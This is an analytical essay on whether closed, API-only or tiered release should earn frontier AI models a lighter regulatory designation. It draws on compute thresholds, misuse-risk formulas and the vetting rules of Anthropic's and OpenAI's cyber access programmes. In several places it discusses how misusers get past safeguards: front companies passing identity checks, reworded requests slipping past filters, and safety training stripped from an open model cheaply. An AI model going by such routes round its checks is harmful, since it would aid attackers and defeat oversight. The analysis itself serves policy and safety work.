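# API-only and tiered access as grounds for a lighter regulatory designation of AI models

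## Release modes and regulatory designation

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own servers and answer requests that customers send over the internet, or it can post the model online for anyone to download. Many companies also sort their customers into tiers, giving more capability to those they have checked than to the general public. Governments have begun to place models in legal categories, a step known as designation, based mainly on how much computation went into training them. The categories for models that might cause large-scale harm carry heavier duties. There is a case for giving models that stay on the provider's servers, behind identity checks and rules on use, a lighter designation than they would get based on their training alone.

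A company can keep or release a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes them as the values that determine how a model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The provider of a closed model and its hosting partners keep the weights, and customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves that term for models that also come with their other essential components, such as code and training data, under terms that let anyone use, study,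 change and share them.

Publishing weights is hard to undo. As NTIA notes, a developer can take them off a hosting site, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

### From internal use to open download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, ranging from a secret model to one anyone can download, based on systems that developers announced from 2018 to 2022. A slightly different set of six levels suits the regulatory question better, because it separates vetted customers from the public and ordinary use from retraining.

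In the most closed release mode, only the developer's staff can use the model. Outsiders knew about Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, but had no access to it. The next mode extends access to vetted partners. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of a Google Cloud service that recognises the faces of certain celebrities, which Google offers only to some customers. Trusted-access programs, which give vetted users more capability or fewer blocks than the public gets, also belong in this category. A public API is open to almost anyone with an account, as OpenAI's was for GPT-4. A fine-tuning API also lets customers train the model on their own data, while the altered version stays on the provider's servers. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, launched in August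 2023, as a notable exception to the usual limits of hosted models.

The next release modes give people outside the developer copies of the weights. In a gated download, the developer sends the file to people who apply for it, as Meta did with its language model OPT-175B. Solaiman considers this gating unreliable because an approved user can forward the file, though it still provides some barrier. An open download requires no application. One example is BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built together, and whose other components were also published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the boundary between closed and open-weight models at the point where release becomes irreversible.

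In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Brammer (2023) tried to rate how much each step adds to the danger. Her gradient has seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, and she rates each one for several kinds of risk. The table compares her ratings for malicious use with the six steps above.

| Step | Who holds the weights | Brammer's rating for malicious use |
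|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer | Low |
| Vetted partners | Developer and its hosts | No separate rating |
| Public API | Developer and its hosts | Low-medium |
| Fine-tuning API | Developer and its hosts | No rating |
| Gated download | Developer and approved applicants | Medium-high |
| Open download | Anyone | Medium-high, or high if every component is public |

The gaps in the last column make it hard to base a rule on it. Brammer's second API level, rated medium, differs from the ordinary one in how much users can learn about the model's workings, not in how carefully the provider has vetted those users. She also assumes that API users cannot fine-tune the model, although OpenAI was already selling fine-tuning through its API when her report came out. The ratings are a working group's judgement, informed by interviews and a survey. Their order is reasonable, but nobody measured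 the distances between the levels.

A model can also move along the gradient. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, holding back the larger versions while it studied possible misuse. Solaiman classes this as a staged release and notes that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today. A release mode therefore describes a model at a given time, and a legal category based on it would need some way to account for later changes.

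The idea that closed release can be a safety measure as well as a way to sell a product owes much to Shevlane, who coined the term "structured access" for it. The developer lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. This requires both use controls and modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be technical, such as training the model to avoid certain outputs, or procedural, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing these by retraining the model or making their own copy. Without them, use controls offer little protection, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

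Shevlane's early example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI approved users before giving them access and sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it would judge case by case (writing social media posts). It could monitor for violations and block the people responsible. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because anyone who downloaded one of the smaller versions could do what they liked with it. But Brammer uses GPT-2 to illustrate structured access, which she takes to mean gradually opening a model. A statute that gave credit for "structured access" without defining it could therefore reward a company for publishing its weights slowly.

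Proposals for API-only and tiered access began as advice to developers about their own products, though Shevlane left room for governments to set standards for who gets which capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes much further and would have regulators administer the tiers, sorting users by whether their purpose is learning, exploration or frontier work. For now, companies design and run the tiers, so any lighter regulatory designation based on them would depend on a private arrangement that the company can change.

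Release mode is also a poor guide to how many people can use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from people's ability to make practical use of it, which depends on their resources, the model's ease of use and how well it performs the task. The paper estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. GPT-4, which was closed, cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $30 per million of output, with no hardware to buy, so it was much easier to use for a person who had only a laptop and could pay those fees.

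Users of closed models may also have bad intentions. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) cites the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 and had used ChatGPT, a closed product. The risk of misuse depends on exposure, meaning how many people who might misuse a model can reach its dangerous capabilities, and how freely. A closed model with a simple interface and weak checks can have high exposure. The hardware barrier to using open-weight models is lower than the $200,000 hardware price suggests. Commercial hosts offered Llama 3.1 405B through an API at $5 per million input tokens, and Solaiman and colleagues mention smaller models, derived from larger ones, that run on a personal computer.

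### Why laws count training computation

Most laws on advanced AI start from a training-compute threshold, which does not depend on any of this. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and legal duties begin above the threshold. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and usually 10^26 FLOP in the United States. The US figure appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same figure into state law.

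Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, reaching the EU threshold would take roughly a thousand of these chips a year, and reaching the American one in the same time would take about ten thousand.

Regulatory thresholds use training compute as a proxy for potential harm partly because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage in the wrong hands. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its error on the data it learns to predict. As the error falls, capabilities tend to rise. A company can also estimate compute before training starts and calculate it before anyone uses the model, and the firm that rents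 out the chips can confirm the figure. Heim and Koessler add that large training runs are expensive, so a threshold mostly exempts small developers.

Training compute is an increasingly rough measure of capability, though. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe several ways to make a model more capable without adding much training compute. A developer can use an existing model to help train a new one, which may cut training compute by a factor of about ten. It can also let the model do more computation each time it answers. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less in training, enough to move a model from well above a threshold to well below it.

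Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They therefore propose using a compute threshold as a first filter, to identify models that regulators should know about and companies should test. They argue that test results, rather than compute, should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Companies should be able to drop any precautions the law imposes at the outset if these later prove unnecessary.

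On this view, a regulator could well consider release mode after the filter, once it has some facts about the model and its users. Release mode would make a poor filter itself. Heim and Koessler consider combining compute with a count of users to catch the most widely used models, but a regulator cannot know that count before release. Release mode has a similar weakness, because it is only a plan before launch and the company can change it afterwards. The compute used in the original training run, by contrast, is fixed once the run ends.

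Even so, pressure for some kind of exception is likely to grow. About 20 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of a voluntary code of practice on the most advanced models, had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the heaviest duties. In 2025 they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

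### Category, duties and means of compliance

The law involves three separate decisions: which category a model falls in, which duties that category carries, and how a company may meet those duties. Companies and regulators arguing about how much credit closed release deserves can easily misunderstand each other if they have different decisions in mind.

The EU rules separate a model's category from the measures its provider takes to reduce risk. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also put a model in that category by its own decision. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The code of practice gives examples of suitable measures for reducing the risks, including limits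 on API access.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it only through an API, to customers whose identity it has checked. If closed release counts as a means of compliance, the model stays in the heavier category and the company owes every duty, but it can cite these checks as part of its argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The regulator sees the test results and can disagree.

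Credit could also mean lighter duties within the same category. The European Commission's code already lets small companies file less detailed reports on their models. A law could similarly require fewer reports from a company that does not release its model's weights, while still requiring it to test the model and report incidents.

Changing the category is a much bigger step. The company would shed all its duties under the old category, including the testing and incident reports a regulator would use to judge whether the access checks were working. If the company later relaxed those checks or published the weights, someone would have to notice and move the model back to the stricter category, by which time thousands of people might have downloaded it.

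API-only or tiered access justifies a lighter designation only if it lowers the risk so much, and so reliably, that the model belongs in a lighter category than its training compute or capabilities would put it in. Someone can believe that an API is safer than a public download and still oppose a lighter designation because they think lighter duties, or credit towards meeting them, would be enough.

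## How closed release is supposed to lower risk

The case for a lighter designation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model contributes to deliberate harm only if it is capable enough to help and someone who wants to do harm can get at that capability.
2. Closed release limits how many such people can get at it, and how freely.
3. Someone outside the company can check that the limit works.
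4. Legal duties should follow risk.
5. A closed model should therefore carry lighter duties than its training compute or capability alone would bring.

Support for this argument is scattered. Different authors have defended different steps, often while recommending something other than lighter duties.

The least disputed step in the argument is that harm requires both a capable model and access to it. Google DeepMind's plan against misuse, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), therefore aims to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities by protecting the weights, training the model suitably and adding controls to the deployed system. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that testing how good a model is at hacking is not enough to tell whether criminals will use it. Their use also depends, for example, on whether the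 model makes their existing operations much cheaper, and few attackers had adopted AI in early 2025.

Shevlane argues that closed release limits access because the provider keeps control after launch. A provider that runs the model itself can change its rules, cap the number of requests each customer sends and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares this with open release. The provider's servers run only the model it tested, which it can still repair or retire. After an open release, other people retrain the model, compress it, merge it with others, connect it to tools and upload the results, which others then alter further. The provider tested only the original, and nothing ensures that anyone tests the altered versions before people use them. The paper cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama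 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

That comparison is convincing about what a provider could do, but it doesn't show how much misuse the provider would prevent. The paper's graphs of access and capability are illustrations, not based on measurements. Its version of closed release is also strict. Only vetted organisations use the most capable models, and the provider keeps full records of who they are and what they do. An ordinary public API may have few of those controls.

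Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, come closest to concluding that closed models warrant a lighter designation. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models. They write that closed models "can tolerate higher risk thresholds" because safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk. But they are advising developers on what to release, and they conclude that open-weight models need more cautious limits. *MAIAM* also cites *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models.

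The main sceptics are Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They accept that the provider of a closed model can, in theory, block people who misuse it. They focus on the marginal risk of an open model, meaning how much it adds to the risk from closed models and from older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that in most cases earlier studies hadn't clearly assessed this marginal risk. The benefit of closed release is therefore unknown rather than zero. The paper also dates from when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and today's models can do far more.

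*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a method for checking how well safeguards limit misuse. Its hypothetical case involves novices using an AI assistant to try to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort this takes. The developer then estimates how much the safeguards would slow real misusers and what annual risk would remain. The method assumes that novices would make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant, only more slowly. It is less useful for assessing the risk from experts, who might need to ask for much less.

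Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter because they think duties should depend on risk. In their view, the more burdensome a duty is, the more closely its trigger should track risk.

One can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. *MAIAM* also ties rules to risk, but it uses capability to decide how closed a model has to be. A regulator would place each model in the highest tier indicated by any one of its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, or its declared use and safety record. Declaring a harmless purpose could not lower the tier. A company that kept a top-tier model behind an API would only be meeting the terms of that tier.

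The difference in risk could justify extra duties for open models just as well as lighter duties for closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a debate over whether some open models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or get special exemptions. Which approach is justified depends partly on what kind of release lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the heavier duties. Heim and Koessler named four models that had passed the EU threshold by July 2024, according to official reports or estimates: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5. All four were closed. If the duties were written for models like these, reducing them for closed release would count the same protection twice.

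### Counting expected misuses

A simple formula separates the different things that closed release might do:

**expected successful misuses = would-be misusers × chance of getting access × chance that safeguards fail × chance of not being removed in time × chance that the model's help suffices**

If anyone who wants an open-weight model can get it, strip out its safeguards and keep it for good, the three middle chances are all 1. With a closed model, each can be lower. The table shows this for two groups of misusers, using only invented figures.

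| | Unskilled misusers | Skilled misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that the model's help suffices | 1% | 20% |
| Successes with open release | 10 | 2 |
| Access × safeguards fail × not removed | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567 |
| Successes with closed release | 0.3 | 1.13 |
| Reduction | 97% | 43% |

Together the two groups succeed 12 times with the open model and about 1.43 times with the closed one, a fall of 88%. But this counts every success as equally harmful. If each skilled success does 100 times as much harm as an unskilled one, total harm falls by only 46%, from 210 units to about 114. Giving skilled successes even more weight would push the reduction down towards 43%.

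Assuming the same reduction in harm for every closed model would therefore be badly wrong for some. A regulator who assumed an 88% reduction for this one would expect about 25 units of harm and get four and a half times as many. The right figure depends on whom the model helps, and there doesn't seem to be a general rule about that. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from experts and simulated experts, and found no consistent pattern of AI helping low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse.

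The credit might also shrink as a model improves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the points at which leading AI companies say their models need stronger protection. For biological weapons, the lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern help for novices or people with basic technical training, and the higher ones concern help for experts or teams with expert backing. If skilled people get past access checks as easily as the table assumes, closed release would reduce risk less at the higher threshold, where the possible harm is greater.

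The last factor in the formula also needs care, because some misusers would succeed without the model. Suppose unskilled people had a 0.8% chance of success using only a search engine. Closed release keeps the model's help from all but about 30 of the 1,000, but the other 970 would still succeed about 7.8 times. Total successes would fall from 10 to about 8, so closed release would remove nearly all of the model's contribution but only about a fifth of the harm. Kapoor and colleagues ask for this comparison with what misusers could do without the model. Misusers could also use an open-weight model instead of a search engine. Any benefit of closed release would therefore be temporary, since open models match closed ones within months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

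### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula to compare release modes. They measure exposure relative to a public API, which they set at 1:

**exposure = access × capability retained × throughput × chance of escaping detection + leakage**

Capability retained is how much of the model's ability an attacker can still use, and throughput is how much work the attacker can get out of it. Leakage is added at the end, so it sets a minimum level of exposure however good the other controls are. A leak does the most damage where the checks had been working best. In the invented example above, a 5% chance that the weights leak to everyone would raise the unskilled misusers' successes from 0.3 to about 0.79, but the skilled misusers' only from 1.13 to 1.18.

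They apply the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The table gives their central estimates of the extra harm from cyberattacks.

| Release mode | Exposure | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
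| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Releasing a model through a public API instead of as a download halves the harm, and limiting the API to vetted customers cuts the remaining harm by more than 99%. If these figures are roughly right, API-only release is a weak ground for a lighter designation, and the case for one depends almost entirely on vetting.

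But the exposure figures, including the factor of two for open weights and the tiny values for trusted access, are the paper's own acknowledged guesses. The table shows what follows from those guesses and can't confirm them. The dollar amounts also depend on an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. And the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from the less skilled attackers, the public API figure would fall to $30.7 billion.

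The paper uses $1 billion a year as a rough limit, a figure taken from California's definition of a catastrophe, which applies to single incidents. To stay below it, a provider would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public API level. The paper treats this as a target for auditors to test and doesn't claim that any company's trusted-access program meets it.

Their figures for trusted access follow the same pattern as the invented example. Exposure is 0.001 for the least skilled criminals and 0.09 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Skilled criminals who break into large companies' networks cause about a quarter of the harm under a public API, but about half of the remaining harm under trusted access. For safety filters, they instead assume slightly lower exposure for the most skilled attackers. The invented example may understate how well filters work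 against experts, or their figures may overstate it.

### Objections and replies

Multiplying the factors gives the right answer only if each chance is calculated for people who got past the earlier hurdles. Someone who can set up a front company to pass an identity check probably also knows how to word requests so that filters miss them, and averages across all misusers hide that connection. Suppose a company reported such averages for the 1,010 misusers in the invented example: about 31% get access, safeguards fail 20% of the time, half of the misusers escape removal and 1.2% get enough help. Multiplying 1,010 by these rates gives 0.38 expected successes, but counting the two groups separately gives 1.43, nearly four times as many.

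A defender of the formula can fix much of this by estimating each group separately. Anterola and colleagues propose doing so for biological attacks, although they ignore links between the stages of a cyberattack. Methods that misusers share are harder to account for, because if someone publishes a reliable way past the filters, the safeguards may fail for everyone at once. The best reply is that a provider can also repair its model for all its users, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

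A more serious problem is that the formula covers only people who misuse a model after its launch. Heim and Koessler point out that the number of users may be a poor measure of the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, or that someone steals it before deployment. Closed release doesn't make a model's goals safer or prevent theft before launch.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control over AI out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. By the same reasoning, keeping weights private does not count as reducing that risk. Anterola and colleagues also account for release mode for only some risks. They adjust for it when they estimate harm from cyberattacks, but their threshold for AI that speeds up AI research depends only on how fast a company's models are improving.

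Defenders of closed release can accept this and argue more narrowly that closed release could count towards duties on customer misuse, while duties on testing, security and internal use stayed the same. That position is reasonable, but it means accepting the heavier designation with some lighter duties within it.

Closed release might also fail to limit access. A popular API can reach millions of people, and EU law lists user numbers among the criteria for its heavier category. By contrast, Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse the largest open-weight models, because those models are hard to run and retrain. In the invented example, a closed model's help reaches 3% of the unskilled misusers. If fewer than 3% of them could use the open version, it would pose less risk from this group than the closed one. For skilled misusers, the threshold is about 57%.

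However, most misusers could use a commercial host instead of running the model themselves. Kapoor and colleagues note that, by default, the developer doesn't see what people do there. They suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with specialised hosts, but a misuser could choose one that doesn't monitor. One skilled person can also remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else. So the 3% condition probably fails for any open model that is cheap to rent, though it might hold for a while for a very large new one.

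Kapoor and colleagues object that closed release gives developers too much power, because the developer alone decides how the model may behave. Shevlane argues that publishing the weights lets each user use the model freely but gives them no say over how others use it. On this view, the way to share that power is to put access decisions under public rules. This answers the critics well, but it is awkward for supporters of a lighter designation, because that designation would loosen public control over the companies making those decisions.

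Closed release can also make it harder to check whether its limits work. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need the weights for some studies of how models work and how secure they are. They also note that companies often retire closed models, so nobody can repeat earlier research on them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that limits on publishing weights would reduce transparency and slow safety research.

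Some of that scrutiny is possible without publishing anything. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and send back the results. Governments could require companies to offer a minimum level of such access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes special access for academics and raises the question of how to allocate it fairly. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers start with closed or structured access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period and they are confident they can manage the risks.

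A researcher with a copy of the model's weights could test how easily its refusals give way, but not whether the provider's identity checks catch false names or how quickly the provider closes bad accounts. Anterola and colleagues say an auditor would need to know how often the checks accept people they should reject, how often misuse escapes monitoring, how many accounts criminals take over, how easily someone could buy access through a third party and how well the company protects the weights. Some of these figures may not be public for every release mode. Anterola and colleagues add that enforcing a common standard would require an oversight body with the power to demand such audits and penalise companies whose claims don't hold up, and that no existing law provides one.

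## Identity checks and trusted-access programs

If vetting matters as much as Anterola and colleagues' estimates suggest, a regulator needs to know what companies find out about customers before giving them access. Banks must establish who their customers are, partly to stop criminals moving money, through checks known as "know your customer". The AI version also covers what the customer wants to use the model for. Two cybersecurity programs, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak, publish enough of their rules for an outsider to follow the process from sign-up to approval.

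Cybersecurity needs these checks because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. A request to find a flaw in a program and prove that it can be exploited could come from the team that maintains the program or from someone planning to rob its users. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work for this reason. Such blocking also hinders defenders, many of whom were facing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A company often can't tell from the request alone whether it is legitimate, so it has to assess the person making it.

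### What each check establishes

Every paying customer goes through some basic checks. An email address gives the company a way to reach the account holder, and a payment leaves a record with a bank or card issuer, but neither proves who is using the account. The user's IP address suggests which country they are in, which helps enforce rules about location but not nationality. For example, a French engineer working in Singapore looks like any other user there.

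Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, says that individuals who want fewer blocks on cyber work must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A match between the applicant and the photo shows that they are probably the person named on the document, but it can't show what they intend to do. The check is also a weak test of nationality, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't record citizenship. Even a passport shows only one nationality of someone who may have two.

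Before OpenAI checks individuals' identity, it requires them to have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in. The key makes it much harder for a thief with a stolen password to take over a vetted account, but an approved user could still lend it to someone else.

For organisations, Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a business registration number. OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-verification company, which emails the organisation's contact to start the check. OpenAI then decides for itself whether the organisation is suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Front companies also have registration numbers. Registration records show that a company exists and where, but not necessarily who controls it or what passports its staff hold.

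Applicants also describe their security work, and those seeking the higher tiers must prove it. A testing firm applying for Anthropic's middle tier needs one of four credentials in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have existed for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

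Asking for a record of real work makes a hastily invented company easier to spot, but most of these credentials show competence, which a spy or criminal with a real security career would also have. Anthropic also asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though at the time of the application this is only a promise.

Anthropic aims to review applications for its lowest tier in two days, which probably leaves little time to look beyond documents and public records. Its target for the middle tier is two weeks, though high demand has slowed those reviews, and it has no target for the top tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI also reviews every request and doesn't let customers buy access through a contract.

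Approval comes with conditions, some of which the company can enforce better than others. Anthropic's middle tier requires an organisation to run background checks on staff, use devices it controls and limit outgoing network traffic, but the organisation attests to its own compliance. Other conditions are built into the product. For example, if a customer using Anthropic's API console exceeds its permitted number of users, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

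Neither company's guide sets a schedule for repeat identity checks, but both companies have tightened the conditions for users they have already approved. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet its new account-security rules, and Anthropic will ban long-lived API keys, the codes that software uses to log in, from its lowest tier on 15 December. These changes protect accounts from theft but wouldn't reveal that an approved company had changed hands.

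### Resale and end users

A business customer may have its own customers, whom the AI company has never checked. Checks at admission also can't rule out an approved customer selling access later. Both companies limit approval to internal work by default. OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak access, passing other people's requests through it, or building it into products for outsiders.

Anthropic makes exceptions one service at a time. In what it calls a managed service, a security firm's staff use the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. The client never writes a request or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers send it their own requests. These limits are sensible because they restrict what an unvetted end user could do with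 the model, rather than relying only on the user's promises.

OpenAI has gone further in letting security vendors serve their own customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described a partner program that let vendors use GPT-5.5, with trusted access, in products and services they sell. OpenAI widened the program in August, as its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced. Many more organisations can benefit this way, but safety then depends partly on how well each vendor knows its customers. A rule that counted only the AI company's direct customers would miss the vendors' customers.

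### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic first gave a small group of selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

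In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing and let vetted security teams use Anthropic's less cyber-capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks.

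On 6 October Anthropic combined the two programs into one with three tiers. All three give access to the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. What differs is how much of the blocking Anthropic removes:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming reported flaws. Individuals and organisations can apply.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems and the writing of exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 approved users.
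- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. An organisation can have up to 25 approved users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Glasswing's members are moving into Specialized Access, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. If all roughly 200 member organisations moved and filled every place, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access.

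No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic's filters may still block permitted work by approved users while the company refines them.

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program so that it can look for misuse, with one main exception. An organisation that already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the program for internal work without Anthropic keeping its data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. By default, it wants people to be able to review automated warnings, and it has limited access through Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support this review.

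The October change matters for any estimate of exposure. In April, only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Now an independent researcher with a photo ID, a paid plan and a plausible account of their security work can apply for access. Defense Access keeps more of the filters than the top tier does, so this isn't the same as opening the top tier to individuals. But Anterola and colleagues' estimates have a single row for trusted access, and the users and permissions it covers now vary widely, even within one company.

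### OpenAI's program and how it compares

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove that they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI announced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

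OpenAI varies the models as well as the safeguards. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards. Red reduces refusals on those two models as well and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model built for security work. Red customers need separate approval for the more capable GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first.

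| Tier | Who can apply | Main conditions | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; secure login | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet for defensive work |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations | Proof of testing work; background checks; controlled devices | The same models for authorised attack testing |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations | Review with the US government; tighter device security | The same models for testing critical systems |
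| OpenAI: Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity or business check; hardware key for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models |
| OpenAI: Red | Organisations | Separate approval; single company login system | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Red organisations | Further approval; by default, API access only from listed internet addresses | GPT-6 Cyber |

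OpenAI's approach has an advantage for a regulator who cares about capability. If a Blue customer turns out to be a criminal, the newest models still refuse as they would for the public. Under Anthropic's approach, a criminal in the lowest tier has the strongest models, and safety depends on the remaining filters. But a defender in OpenAI's lower tier has to protect real systems with older models.

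Admission to the upper tiers removes a lot of protection against misuse. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. In the formula for expected misuses, vetting lowers the chance of getting access, but admission sharply raises the chance that safeguards fail.

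Those two figures give a rough idea of how accurate the vetting has to be. Suppose every would-be misuser can reach the public model and sends the same number of requests like those in the test. Daybreak Red would complete as many harmful requests as the public model if the vetting let in about 1.6% of the misusers (1.5 / 95 ≈ 0.016). The real limit could be higher, because misusers may find wordings that the public model doesn't refuse, which would make Red's contribution look smaller, or lower, because they would get more from a model built for such work.

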